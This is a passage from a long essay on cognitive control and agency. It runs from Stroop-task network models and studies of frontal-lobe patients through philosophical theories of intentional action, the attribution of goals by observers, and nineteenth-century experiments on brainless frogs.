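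But utilization behaviour is less common than Lhermitte's figures suggest. Iaccarino and colleagues describe a study of 60 patients with brain damage, including 30 with frontal lobe damage. None used objects the examiner had merely left nearby. Three of the 30 frontal patients used objects under Lhermitte's procedure, and 12 did when objects suddenly appeared while they were describing everyday activities. Damage to the thalamus, the caudate nucleus or the white matter that connects brain regions can also cause the behaviour. The frontal lobes may therefore be only one part of the circuit that keeps people from using whatever is in reach.

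### Naming the colour of a word

Norman and Shallice's theory left open how a supervisor could favour the right schema. Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, proposed a mechanism. The prefrontal cortex maintains activity that represents a goal and the means to it, and this activity sends extra excitation, or bias signals, to the pathways that serve the goal. In their example, a visitor to England stands at a kerb. Her habit is to look left, but she needs to look right. As long as the knowledge that she is in England stays active, it supports the weaker pathway from seeing the kerb to looking right. If that activity fades, she looks left again. After enough crossings, the new pathway becomes strong enough to work without the prefrontal bias.

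The Stroop task creates the same conflict. When the word GREEN appears in red ink, a person has to say "red" despite the stronger habit of reading the word. The ink colour hardly interferes with reading the word. Patients with frontal damage find the task difficult, especially when the instructions change often.

Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990), in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*, built a simple network that performs this task. Two pathways lead to the same spoken responses, one from the ink colour and the other from the written word. The connections in the word pathway are stronger, because people have practised reading far more than naming colours. The network also has two task units, one for colour naming and one for word reading, and each sends activity to the intermediate units of its own pathway.

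A simplified version with made-up numbers shows what a task unit does. Suppose red ink sends 2 units of activity along the colour pathway, and the word GREEN sends 4 along the word pathway. Each intermediate unit passes on only the part of its input that exceeds 3. With both task units off, nothing from the ink gets through, while the word gives "green" a support of 1, so the network reads the word.

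Now suppose the colour-naming unit adds 3 to every intermediate unit in the colour pathway. The unit for red ink receives 5 and passes on 2. The unit for green ink gets the same extra 3, but there is no green ink, so it only reaches the threshold and passes on nothing. "Red" now beats "green" by 2 to 1. The colour-naming unit added the same amount to red and green, so it can't have supplied the answer. If the word RED appeared in green ink, the same unit would make the network produce "green".

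The threshold is essential because, if the intermediate units passed on everything they received, the task unit would add as much to "green" as to "red" and the word would still determine the response. Cohen and colleagues used a smooth curve instead of a sharp threshold, with a similar effect.

These numbers also reproduce the interference. When the word RED appears in red ink, "red" wins by 3 to 0, a wider margin than 2 to 1. When the task is reading, the word-reading unit raises the support from the word GREEN to 4, and the red ink contributes nothing. Practice can make the task unit unnecessary. If practice raised the ink's signal from 2 to 5, "red" would win by 2 to 1 with both task units off. How automatic a process is therefore varies by degree and depends on what it competes with. *Learning and Automaticity* cites experiments in which colour naming seems controlled when it competes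 with word reading, but automatic when it competes with shape naming.

In this model, the route from the ink to the spoken word bypasses the task unit. Miller and Cohen compare the prefrontal cortex to a railway switch operator, who chooses a train's track but does not carry the passengers. Damage to such a system should disturb the coordination of an action's parts but leave the parts themselves intact. Miller and Cohen mention a patient who stirred coffee before adding the cream.

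In the model, a very simple goal-holder can overcome a strong habit. This doesn't prove that the brain contains one, since other networks might produce the same pattern of responses.

### Goals that people remember but do not act on

A goal can also be active and still fail to control the response. If the colour-naming unit in the example adds only 1.5, support for "red" is 0.5 and the network reads the word, even though that unit is still on. Something similar seems to happen in some people with frontal damage.

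Shallice and Paul Burgess developed the multiple errands test, which sent people to a shopping street near a London hospital. They had to buy items such as a brown loaf and a packet of fruit pastilles, collect the information they needed for a postcard, and spend as little as possible. A second, indoor test required them to divide their time among six simple tasks. In *Deficits in strategy application following frontal lobe damage in man* (1991), Shallice and Burgess gave two such tests, each lasting 15 to 30 minutes, to three people whose head injuries involved prefrontal structures. All three had severe difficulties and typically spent too long on one task.

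They nevertheless scored well on tests of perception, language and intelligence, and two also did well on other tests of frontal-lobe function. Shallice and Burgess ruled out poor memory and lack of motivation as explanations. They concluded that the patients could not reactivate an intention after a delay without a cue from the situation. The woman on her way home needs the ability they lacked. Ordinary tests may miss the problem because the examiner presents one task at a time and tells the patient when to begin, so the patient has much less need to keep the goal in mind.

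Three patients are too few to show which part of the prefrontal cortex matters, particularly since head injuries often damage several areas. But they show that a person can lose this ability while keeping most of what psychologists measure as intelligence.

Duncan, Emslie and colleagues (1996), in *Intelligence and the frontal lobe*, studied a milder failure that they called goal neglect. A person understands and remembers a task requirement but disregards it, as though it had slipped her mind. In one task, letters and digits appeared in pairs, and participants read out the letters on one side. A plus or minus sign then showed which side to read next. Some people ignored the sign even though they could state the rule afterwards.

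Goal neglect was extremely common after frontal damage, but some healthy people showed it too. It occurred when the task was new, mistakes had no obvious consequences and people had several requirements to meet at once. Under these conditions it was closely linked to general intelligence, the ability supposed to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Duncan and colleagues proposed that the frontal lobes activate the requirements of a task and that general intelligence largely reflects this process.

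Knowing a rule is evidently not enough to make it guide behaviour. The bias theory can explain this, because it holds that the rule must also stay active and send a strong enough signal to the relevant pathways. But the results from healthy people support a separate goal-holder less well, because a goal spread across the whole brain might also weaken when several requirements compete.

### Replacing the supervisor with mechanisms

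In the Stroop model, the researcher turns on the task unit, just as a participant is given an instruction. The woman at the corner has to remember the milk herself. If we explain this by adding another controller, the homunculus regress starts again.

Miller and Cohen try to stop the regress with a gate that learns when to open. The prefrontal cortex has to maintain goals despite distraction but still change them when something important happens. Cells in the midbrain release bursts of dopamine when an unexpected event predicts a reward, and these bursts might open the gate to a new goal. For example, someone walking to work sees a 20-dollar bill on the ground and stops to pick it up. At first such openings would be partly exploratory. When one leads to a good result, dopamine also strengthens the connections that were active at the time, so the gate becomes more likely to open in similar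 circumstances without any part of the system having to understand why it should.

Badre describes how the basal ganglia might serve as this gate. Their circuits release a movement by ceasing to hold it back, and could treat a goal in the same way. One gate would let the goal into working memory, and another would let it influence behaviour. The goal of buying milk could then stay in storage during the working day and begin to affect action only at the corner. Brain scans, patient studies and drug experiments provide some support for this idea. Hazy, Frank and O'Reilly used similar learned gates to try to explain control without a homunculus.

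Verbruggen and colleagues divide the control of action into detecting a signal, selecting a response and carrying it out. Preparation, rules in memory and the results of earlier actions adjust these processes. In *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control*, Vandierendonck replaces the "central executive" of older theories of memory with a store for the current task, a collection of learned rules and an engine that applies the strongest rule matching the contents of memory. For example, if the store contains "buy milk" and one rule is to turn left at the corner when buying milk, the engine applies that rule at the corner. This only requires matching patterns, not information about what the milk is for.

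These theories largely answer the objection that a controller must be a little person in the head, but they explain how people keep and switch goals better than how they form new ones. Miller and Cohen give the example of someone who agrees to wink whenever they say "bumblydoodle". She can follow this rule at once, although she has never been rewarded for it. They suggest that the prefrontal cortex forms new representations as needed, but acknowledge that nobody has shown their learning mechanisms can explain such flexibility. It was also unclear whether a learned gate could replace one part of a plan and keep the rest, as a chess player does when she changes her next move but not her strategy.

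Zhou and colleagues think this kind of gap allows the homunculus to persist. No modern theory explicitly includes one, but many computational models start with activity that already encodes the relevant goals or rules, and don't explain where it came from. Other models treat control as a cost-benefit calculation, as in economics. This criticism is fair against theories about the origin of goals, but weaker against the claim that some component stores them, because that component could exist even if nobody knows how the goals got there.

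### One controller, several or none

John Duncan, who led the work on goal neglect, argues for a single general system. Badre describes an experiment in which Fedorenko and colleagues scanned people's brains while they did easy and hard versions of many different tasks. In each participant, the harder versions activated much the same areas of the frontal and parietal lobes. Duncan calls these areas the multiple demand system and thinks it divides a difficult problem into parts and directs attention to each in turn.

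Supporters of a single controller often rely on finding no difference between kinds of control, and a badly designed experiment will also find none. The multiple demand theory does make a positive prediction, that any hard task will engage the system. But the areas involved form at least two networks, whose activity rises and falls separately even during tasks that require control. Damage to one network weakens the connections within it but not those within the other. Badre thinks this is strong evidence for two networks, though no study has cleanly shown what each does.

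The evidence for a separate stopping system is more direct. In the stop-signal task, people begin to respond on every trial but must cancel the response when an occasional signal appears. Damage to part of the right frontal lobe impairs this ability. Mice stopped licking when researchers stimulated cells in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure connected to the frontal lobes. When the researchers inhibited the nucleus, a surprising stimulus no longer made the mice stop. So at least one form of control has its own circuit, although that circuit could stop an action without representing a goal.

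Even if the brain has several controllers, one could still direct the others. Some theorists expect to find it at the front of the prefrontal cortex, the part furthest from sensory and motor areas. *Integrative frontal-parietal dynamics supporting cognitive control* examined brain scans from two groups, of 24 and 25 people, who sometimes had to remember an item for a later trial while doing something else. Areas close to the sensory and motor regions dealt mainly with the present stimulus, and the furthest areas dealt with what the person would need later. Areas at either end tended to suppress those at other levels, whereas areas in the middle excited all of them. If these estimates of influence are right, the middle of the system combines plans for later with responses to the present, and the front does not direct the rest.

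Zhou and colleagues raise a more basic problem with looking for a central controller in such a system. When brain regions influence one another in loops, the region that seems to lead depends on where the scientist starts tracing the loop. They describe possibilities ranging from control by a few specialised regions to temporary hierarchies that form and dissolve as tasks change, and they don't regard these as mutually exclusive.

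Badre takes the strong version of Eisenreich and colleagues' case against controllers to mean that no group of neurons has the job of representing a goal or directing actions towards it. He replies that this view has little positive evidence and relies mostly on doubts about studies of brain damage and brain scans. He considers many of those studies' findings consistent and robust. Scientists still disagree about what the networks do, but that isn't a good reason to doubt that the networks exist.

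Badre does take seriously one alternative from Eisenreich and colleagues, that the prefrontal cortex might be part of the route from stimulus to action instead of biasing the route from outside. Many prefrontal neurons respond to combinations of features, such as a particular picture under a particular rule, and a population of them could connect each combination with the right response. When monkeys made mistakes, their prefrontal activity distinguished fewer such combinations. On this view, the cells that hold the goal also help carry out the task, so the controller would not be separate from what it controls.

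Earl Miller, one of the two scientists behind the bias theory, now gives a larger role to activity across the cortex. Interviewed by Isaacs-Thomas (2026) for *How Does the Brain Control Itself?*, he proposes that brain waves organise the neurons needed for a thought or action, like a stencil laid over the cortex. The prefrontal cortex remains central to his theory, but the wave pattern that controls processing can extend well beyond that region.

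### Telling a goal-holder from a distributed goal

The part of the brain that holds a goal can contain millions of neurons and span several regions, as long as those neurons form a distinct component. If the goal is instead a state of the whole network that perceives and acts, no damage should remove the goal and leave perception, language and familiar skills nearly intact.

The patients who failed the multiple errands test came close to this pattern, which favours a goal-holder. Miller and Cohen also cite evidence that prefrontal damage impairs new learning but spares well-practised tasks. This is expected if the prefrontal cortex biases other pathways, but harder to explain if practised actions still pass through it. Utilization behaviour results from injuries in scattered places, which makes the location of a goal-holder less certain, because cutting a connection can have the same effect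 as destroying a region it connects.

Stimulation could provide a sharper test. In the Stroop task, stimulating a response should make a person more likely to say "red" whatever she sees, whereas stimulating the goal of colour naming should make her more likely to name the ink, whatever its colour. Experimenters have not yet changed a human goal this selectively. Derek Nee and Mark D'Esposito applied magnetic stimulation to several frontal regions, and the effects on behaviour broadly matched the direction of influence they had inferred from brain scans. These results suggest that the regions contribute to control, but a region could contribute without holding the goal.

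Network control theory, a mathematical approach from engineering, starts from the brain's wiring. In its simplest form, it calculates a region's next activity by adding up the activity of each connected region, multiplied by the strength of the connection, and any outside input. Researchers can then work out how much input, where and when, would move the whole brain from one pattern of activity to another. Densely connected networks are good at moving the brain into patterns that are easy to reach, while the two networks within the multiple demand system, which have weaker connections, seem better placed to move it into patterns that are hard to reach. Zhou and colleagues value the theory because it assigns every region some degree of control instead of dividing the brain into controllers and controlled regions.

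However, the researcher chooses the target pattern and supplies the input, so the calculation shows which regions would make good controllers but doesn't explain what sets their goals. Badre adds that a person's goal is usually a result in the world, such as having a drink, and that many different patterns of brain activity could accompany that result. A thirsty person can tell whether she is drinking but can't sense which of her neurons are firing.

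## The case that intentional action needs an agent

Suppose neuroscientists could trace every signal that turned the woman towards the shop for her milk, whether the signals came from a single part that held the goal or from thousands of interacting parts. Their account would explain what made her legs carry her left at the corner. Some philosophers think it would still leave out the woman, because it would describe a series of events without describing anyone acting.

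The philosopher Jennifer Hornsby makes this objection in *Agency and Alienation* (2004) through an imaginary student called Jane. Jane learns about electrical impulses and the chemistry of nerves, and her teachers tell her that she now knows everything that happens when someone moves his arm at will. She can work out how the arm comes to rise, but she can't find a person in her lessons who raises it. David Hume had learned from anatomy that the will acts on the limbs only through nerves and "animal spirits", and in 1748 he concluded that we have the power to move the spirits but not our limbs. Hornsby thinks that anyone who looks for an agent among the events inside a body will reach conclusions like these.

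Jane's difficulty may come only from how her teachers tell the story. A list of the positions of every water molecule in a valley would not mention a river, even if the valley had one. To show that the agent is really missing, a philosopher has to find something an agent does that the causes in the story, taken together, don't do.

### Causes that go astray

Davidson's climber, who wants to drop his partner but loses his grip through nerves, seems to be such a case. Philosophers call the route from his wish to his slipping fingers a deviant causal chain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry compares it with one that Roderick Chisholm described in 1966. A nephew sets out to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The nephew at least acts, by driving the car, and a theory can exclude his case by requiring the death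 to come about roughly as he planned. This requirement doesn't help with the climber, because people have no plan for how their fingers open.

Christopher Peacocke, John Bishop and other causal theorists have looked for a tighter link between the mental state and the movement. One idea is that the details of the movement must depend on the details of the intention. If the climber had wanted to open only his left hand, or to wait until his partner was above a ledge, his panic would still have loosened his grip in the same way and at the same moment. If he had been letting go on purpose, a different intention would have changed how or when he let go.

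Hornsby mentions a harder case, in which a neuroscientist intervenes between a man's trying to raise his arm and the arm's going up. Suppose she reads his brain and uses electrodes to produce exactly the movement he was trying to make. The movement then depends on every detail of his attempt, yet it seems that she raised his arm. If a chip did her job, we would probably say that he raised it himself with the chip's help. Unlike the chip, the scientist could have decided otherwise, so she is a second agent in the chain. A causal theorist who rules out second agents is using the idea of an agent to explain what an agent does.

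Davidson himself doubted that anyone would find a full definition of the right kind of causing, and Hornsby doesn't attempt one. In her view, a person raises her arm intentionally when it goes up through the exercise of her capacity to raise it at will. Patients with anarchic hand syndrome, whose hand moves against their will after a brain injury, are not exercising that capacity. Hornsby accepts that her account is circular. It sorts the cases correctly but doesn't explain what the capacity consists of, which is the question theories of control are meant to answer.

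### The spider and the pupil

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that causal theorists are wrong to distinguish actions from mere happenings by what came before them. On their view, an action and a mere happening could be exactly alike while they were going on. Frankfurt thought that a person who acts has a special relation to her movement while she is making it, which he called guidance. Guidance doesn't require constant effort. A driver coasting downhill may be content with the car's speed and direction and never adjust either, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to intervene.

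Frankfurt extended the idea to animals with an example that Steward (2022) discusses at length in *Animal Agency*. A spider walks across the ground. Later a child ties strings to its legs and moves them in exactly the same way. The spider makes the first movements but only undergoes the second, just as a person may raise her arm or have someone else lift it. We can recognise the difference without deciding whether spiders have beliefs or intentions, so guidance seems more basic than either.

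*Mind and Reality Lecture 12* asks whether we can be sure that spiders lack intentions. The question is fair because some jumping spiders take detours that lead them away from their prey and out of sight of it, much as Romeo has to. But the argument needs only one animal that moves itself and has no intentions, and a simpler animal than a spider might qualify.

Frankfurt contrasted the spider with the pupils of a person's eyes, which widen when the light fades. He considered this movement purposive, because a mechanism produces and corrects it. But he held that the person does not guide it, because she can't be identified with that mechanism. This raises the question of which mechanisms she can be identified with. If the answer is a supervisor somewhere in her brain, the homunculus regress is again a risk, and the spider would need a supervisor too.

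A better answer is that many more things can affect a movement she guides than one she doesn't. Light and emotion change her pupils, but she can't directly widen them when a doctor asks her to or a friend offers her money. When she reaches for a carton of milk, her hand can slow down, stop or change its target in response to almost anything she notices, wants or remembers. Those influences don't all have to pass through one place. Bruno Laeng and Unni Sulutvedt reported in 2014 that people's pupils widen when they imagine a dark scene, so she could widen hers on purpose indirectly, just as she could raise her pulse by running upstairs. In these cases she guides her imagining or her running, and her pupils or pulse change as a result.

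On this reading, guidance comes in degrees. Breathing is somewhere in the middle, since a swimmer can hold her breath for a minute but not for an hour. Guidance requires a goal, because without one no change of course would count as a correction. But that goal could belong to a whole network. Frankfurt's guidance therefore depends on how the whole animal is organised and doesn't require a central controller.

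### The friend who spoke in anger

People can guide every word they say and still feel that they took no part in saying it. In *What Happens When Someone Acts?* (1992), David Velleman describes meeting an old friend to settle a minor disagreement. The friend's remarks provoke him, his answers get sharper, and they part in anger. Later he realises that his grievances had hardened over several weeks into a resolution to end the friendship, and that this resolution had made his remarks so hurtful. His remarks had the usual mental causes and didn't come from panic or accident. Yet he might well say that his resentment was speaking, not him.

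Velleman concluded that beliefs and desires are not enough to make a person a participant in her own action, because she can always disown them. He did not want to posit an agent separate from the person's mental states, so he looked for a state that nobody can disown while deciding what to do. He proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. Someone who wonders whether to follow even that desire is looking for a reason, so she is already moved by it. The desire adds its strength to whichever motive seems to have the better reasons behind it, much like a goal-holder that biases a competition.

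Michael Bratman instead gives this role to a person's policies about which of her desires to treat as reasons. Hornsby (2004), in *Agency and Actions*, doubts that ordinary people have such policies. If a considerate person had a policy at all, it would probably just be to be considerate. Hornsby also points out that most of what a self-governing person does in a day is unremarkable, and that her self-government isn't limited to the times when some special state causes a movement.

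Alfred Mele replies to Velleman that no desire could be the agent, since agents deliberate and decide and desires do neither. For Mele, the agent is the human being who acts. He thinks the man who quarrelled with his friend did take part, but in a defective way, and he suggests calling this the problem of the "shrinking agent". Mele seems right about the quarrel, since the man listened to his friend and chose words that would hurt. Velleman's example is good evidence that people can be involved in their actions to different degrees, but it doesn't show that explaining action by beliefs and desires leaves the agent out altogether.

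### Asking the agent why

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe held that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it, in the sense that asks for the agent's reasons. Her main example is a man who moves his arm up and down to pump water, pumps the water to fill a house's tank, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there. These are four descriptions of one action, and each one after the first gives the reason for the one before it.

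The pump may also be clicking. If someone asks the man why he is making that noise and he sincerely answers that he hadn't noticed it, he isn't making the noise intentionally. If he answered "No particular reason", he would be accepting that the question applies. Anscombe also thought that people know what they are doing intentionally without having to observe it, so the man doesn't need to watch his arm to know that he is pumping.

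Anscombe's test of whether an action has reasons explains why intention belongs to a person. The basal ganglia can release a movement, but they have no reasons to give for it. But a person who can give reasons may still have little control. Lhermitte's patients said they had wanted to use the objects he gave them, although they would have used almost anything within reach. Anscombe could accept that they used the objects intentionally, because her test doesn't measure how well a person can resist using what is in front of them.

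Animals can't answer Anscombe's question "Why?", yet she was willing to say that a cat stalking a bird has an intention it can't express. Being able to answer therefore can't be essential to having an intention. The cat's behaviour has to have an order of means and ends, in which it crouches to stay hidden and stays hidden to get closer. Anscombe's view doesn't settle whether one part of the cat's brain produces that order or many parts produce it together.

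### The animal and its parts

Hornsby thinks it is a mistake to treat action as a chain of events in which beliefs and desires cause a movement. Many things people do intentionally involve no movement. Someone may refrain from taking a chocolate, or let the telephone ring because she doesn't want to talk. A performer who wants revenge on a producer can spoil the show by drugging the lead actor or by not turning up, and the same desire explains both. According to Hornsby, the desire explains why the performer did what she did, not why some event took place.

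Randolph Clarke replies that people who deliberately fail to act usually have an intention not to act, which plays a causal role. This is quite plausible for the ringing telephone, because something has to hold back the habit of answering. Hornsby's examples show that the causal theory must cover more than movements, but they leave open whether it can.

Hornsby denies that agents cause their actions. A driver who slams on the brakes causes the car to stop, and her slamming on the brakes is simply her causing it to stop. Some philosophers who want to restore the agent's role in explaining action make the common mistake of describing the agent as an extra cause that sets off her own actions, as if she had to break into a chain of nerve impulses. On Hornsby's view, the agent is the whole human being in the driver's seat, so no inner agent is required.

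Steward (2009), in *Animal Agency*, sets out four conditions for being an agent. An agent can move at least parts of what we think of as its body, has some kind of subjective point of view, and has simple mental states such as wanting, trying and perceiving. It also settles some of its own movements, which means that nothing beforehand made those exact movements inevitable. A cockerel that crosses a farmyard towards the shade appears to meet all four conditions, but a paramecium, a single-celled creature that swims by beating tiny hairs, probably doesn't. If a few facts about the temperature and acidity of the water fix where it goes, the paramecium has nothing left to settle. Steward doesn't rule out artificial agents, because she finds nothing in the concept of an agent that requires living matter.

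Steward counts absent-minded scratching and fiddling with jewellery as actions too, even though the person may not intend or want to do them. This is a good reason to separate action from intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several levels, from involuntary behaviour, through goal-directed activity like the spider's, to intentional action and then the autonomous acts of self-conscious agents. Evidence that something acts at one level does not show that it acts at the next.

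Steward's fourth condition is the most controversial. She sometimes puts down two bowls for her cat, one of wet food and one of dry, and in her view the cat may settle which to eat at the moment of eating. But if nothing fixed the choice beforehand, it is hard to say how it differs from chance. Steward acknowledges that her view needs an account of how some results can be neither determined nor random. In *Action as Downward Causation*, Steward (2017) looks for one in biology and argues that when an organism acts, the whole organism influences its own parts.

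In a honeybee swarm, the whole has a mild influence of this kind on its parts, because the share of uncommitted scouts affects how quickly each dancer gains recruits. But that share is only a fact about the other bees, so the bees' effects on one another already explain the influence. Steward needs the whole to make a difference that its interacting parts don't make, and the swarm is not an example of this.

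Split-brain patients also make it harder to say that only the whole animal acts. Surgeons have cut the main connection between the two halves of their brains to treat epilepsy, and in experiments each half can sometimes direct a response to something the other half hasn't seen. Schechter, in *Animals, Agency, and Embodiment*, argues that part of a person can have its own intentions without having its own body. She thinks that a vital aspect of self-awareness still belongs only to the human being. If she is right, parts of a person can act even though only the person can think of the whole body as "me".

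### Control without awareness

These arguments do not require the agent to be conscious of exercising control. Davidson described a cook who adds a spice to a stew to improve the taste. In Davidson's view, the cook acts intentionally even if he is not aware of his reasons, as long as he would have reasoned from them if he had been.

Some researchers think that unconscious influences leave people with little control. In a 1972 experiment by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, 14 of 16 people who had just found a dime in a telephone booth helped a woman who dropped her papers, compared with 1 of 25 who had found nothing. If a dime can affect people this much without their realising it, perhaps they are not in charge of what they do. But the experiment was small, and Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy found no such effect when they repeated it in 1974.

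Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland replied to these researchers in 2009, and the National Humanities Center's *Control* (2010) is a condensed version of their paper. They argue that helping a stranger is a side issue for someone on her way somewhere else, so whether she helps is weak evidence of how well people pursue goals that matter to them. People interrupted during an important task keep thinking about it until they can return to it. In skilled activities such as driving, unconscious processes handle the routine steps and leave attention free for hazards.

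Suhler and Churchland propose that people are in control when the brain regions responsible for control are intact and the relevant brain chemicals are within a suitable range. No single chemical has to be at a normal level, because many combinations work. They don't require consciousness, but they do include the prefrontal cortex, relying on Miller and Cohen's theory that it biases other brain areas towards a goal. Their account therefore needs no conscious supervisor, but it still needs something that holds the goal. It can't be a general definition of control, because researchers have to identify clear cases of controlled behaviour before they can find which brain states accompany it. It also gives no guidance about creatures whose brains are very different from ours.

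### Treating a thing as an agent

Daniel Dennett thinks that a system has beliefs and desires if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and will act sensibly on them, and that there is no further fact to look for. He calls this way of predicting the intentional stance. It would also work on a lectern, if we supposed that the lectern believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to stay there. We would learn nothing from this, because we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was. The stance is far more useful for a person or a chess computer, because nobody could work out their behaviour from physics.

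In his best argument, Dennett imagines Martians who can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he telephones an order for shares. They would still miss a real pattern if they did not see that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements, and that the market would have responded in the same way. Only an observer who thinks about what the broker wants will find this pattern. Reaching the same end by different means is also the mark of purposive behaviour. Dennett's view suits distributed systems well, because the pattern can exist whatever produces it.

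Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) describes a machine that poses a problem for this view. Its programmers store every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark and prints the next line. When the person types again, it finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would talk as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. A robot could work in the same way, with a stored movement for every possible history of signals from its sensors. It would go round obstacles and find its way back after a push, and we could predict its behaviour very well by taking the intentional stance.

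Nobody could build such a machine. If a person had only a hundred sensible things to say at each turn, a conversation of twenty turns would need at least 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, stored replies. A defender of Dennett can therefore say that any real system that behaves this flexibly must do more than look up replies, which makes the stance a good guide in practice. But Block needed the machine only to be possible, because his point was about what intelligence is. His example shows that the process behind the behaviour matters, since making a list of answers longer doesn't turn it into a reasoner. His argument doesn't require that process to have a central controller, though. The accumulators and feedback loops of a distributed system do work out a response, which his machine never does.

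### What observers see

People readily take the intentional stance. Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc moved in and around a box with a door. They asked one group of 34 simply to write down what happened. Only one student described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms. The other 33 described the shapes as living things, mostly people, though two saw birds.

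The experiment shows how little it takes to give an impression of purpose. There was purpose behind the movements, since Heider and Simmel had made the film by moving cut-out shapes by hand, but the students attributed it to the shapes. The triangles, much like the spider on its strings, were being moved by someone else.

Babies also seem to expect movement to serve a goal. In a study by György Gergely and colleagues (1995), which Steward describes, one-year-olds repeatedly watched a small circle jump over an obstacle to reach a large one. The experimenters then removed the obstacle. The babies looked longer when the circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, which suggests that the pointless jump surprised them. They had apparently worked out the small circle's goal and expected it to take an efficient route. They could do this without any idea of what the circle believes,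 so people may recognise goals well before they can think about minds.

Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives the observer a much larger role. Goal-directed behaviour takes many possible starting points to a few end points, so the end state no longer shows where the system began. The laws of physics don't allow that information to vanish, so it must have moved outside the system. Samengo's example is a gas in two connected chambers. A demon opens a door for molecules moving left and shuts it against those moving right, until all the gas is on the left. Ten molecules could start in any of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, left-right arrangements, but they always finish in the same one. An observer who watches only the gas could say that it wants to shrink. If the observer also includes the demon, the ten missing bits of information turn up in its memory and the apparent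 goal disappears.

Samengo concludes that observers create agents by choosing where to draw the agents' boundaries. By this standard the marble in a bowl also has a goal, provided we ignore the heat it gives to the bowl. Samengo adds that people attribute goals only when doing so helps them predict what will happen with reasonable effort, which excludes the marble much as Dennett excludes the lectern. But observers who choose a boundary do not invent the facts inside it. Whether a country's population is growing depends on where its borders are, but once the borders are settled, we can find the answer by taking a census. Samengo's argument does show that a claim about a system's goals is incomplete until someone specifies the system.

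Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, reach a similar conclusion about artificial intelligence, where researchers want to detect goals that a system was never meant to have. One existing measure scores how well the system's behaviour fits the assumption that it is doing its best to reach a given goal. If a mouse is looking for cheese in a maze that contains none, every route is equally good, and the measure can't distinguish searching from wandering. It is also unclear whether the mouse wants a particular piece of cheese, any cheese or just something yellow. They also tried looking inside the system, training up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, but programs that examined the networks' internal settings could only guess which task each had learned.

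Rajcic and Søgaard infer that a measure of goal-directedness shows how well a system fits the observer's model rather than an objective property of the system. Their experiment is weak support for this, because many different settings can make a network do the same thing, and a program that examined the network's activity might have done better. The problem of the cheese is more serious. An experimenter can narrow down the goal by replacing the cheese with something else yellow, much as Powers disturbed one quantity at a time, but there will always be some descriptions of the goal that no test has separated.

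### What a swarm would need

A honeybee swarm flying to a new home is a useful test because its control is distributed. For a causal theorist, the flight would be intentional only if the swarm itself had something like a desire for a good home and a belief about where to find one, and those states guided the flight. Davidson would have denied that the swarm could have such a belief, since he thought that only creatures with language have beliefs. Frankfurt's guidance condition is easier to meet. A swarm turns back if its queen does not come with it, so it can correct its course as a whole, but that would make the flight purposive without making it intentional. Velleman would also require a motive to act on the better reasons, and nothing in the swarm corresponds to one.

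Anscombe's test would require the swarm to have its own reasons for its behaviour, beyond the reasons we might give for what each bee does. Steward would ask whether the swarm has a body and a point of view of its own, and there is little sign of a point of view. Dennett would accept that the swarm has goals, because a beekeeper who assumes that it wants the best available box will usually be right. Block's objection would not exclude the swarm, because the bees actually work out an answer. Samengo would only ask the beekeeper to say whether the honey and the old hive belong to the system.

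The swarm fails the stricter tests because it lacks beliefs, reasons or a point of view, not because it lacks a central controller. Velleman's motive and Suhler and Churchland's prefrontal signals come closest to requiring a controller, but each is at most a goal-holder. The woman buying milk has beliefs, reasons and a point of view. Her brain could settle on the left turn much as a swarm settles on a box, and she could still explain why she took it.

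## Where reflex ends: experiments on frogs without brains

A frog without a brain lacks the basal ganglia and everything else in its head that might select an action or hold a goal. Yet it wipes off acid dabbed on its skin, and if it can't use one foot, it may use another. Nineteenth-century physiologists argued for decades about whether an animal that changes its means to reach the same end must be showing more than a reflex. Some thought the frog was still conscious, and others thought that consciousness does nothing even in an intact animal.

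### Changing feet

The physiologist Marshall Hall had explained reflexes mechanically in the 1830s. A stimulus sends a signal along a nerve to the spinal cord, and the cord sends one back to the muscles without involving the will. Hall knew that brainless frogs wipe away acid, and he took this as support for his view.

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger extended the experiment. Klein (2016), in *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog*, describes the procedure from later textbooks. The experimenter destroys the frog's brain, hangs the animal from a hook and touches its thigh with filter paper soaked in acetic acid. The frog wipes the spot with one foot. The experimenter notes which foot, rinses off the acid and waits five minutes, then amputates that foot and applies the acid again. The frog usually wipes with a different foot or rubs its thigh against something nearby, rather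 than waving the stump.

Pflüger seems to have beheaded his frogs. Later physiologists usually pithed them, pushing a needle into the skull to destroy the brain while leaving the spinal cord. They did not all destroy the same structures, so the early reports are hard to compare. William Rutherford's 1871 result is clearer because he cut below the medulla oblongata, the lowest part of the brain, leaving the frog with only its spinal cord. When the frog lost its preferred foot, it still found another way to wipe off the acid.

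Friedrich Goltz had published two more striking results in 1869. In one, a frog swimming up to the surface met an upturned jar. It swam back down until it was clear of the rim and came up outside. James contrasted this detour with the behaviour of air bubbles. Klein calls this frog brainless without saying which parts of the brain Goltz had left, but it almost certainly still had much more than its spinal cord, since a frog without its cerebellum can't even coordinate a jump. Goltz's other frog had lost only its cerebral hemispheres. When he irritated its hind legs, it hopped towards a window's light and went round a barrier in its way. When he moved the barrier to block that route, it took a different one.

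By the 1870s physiologists largely agreed on which abilities a frog lost as they removed more of its brain from the top down. The table combines Klein's reports of several physiologists' findings.

| What the frog still has | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Everything but the cerebral hemispheres | See, jump, swim and keep its balance | Feed itself or do anything unprompted |
| Cerebellum, medulla and spinal cord | Jump | Keep its balance in difficult positions |
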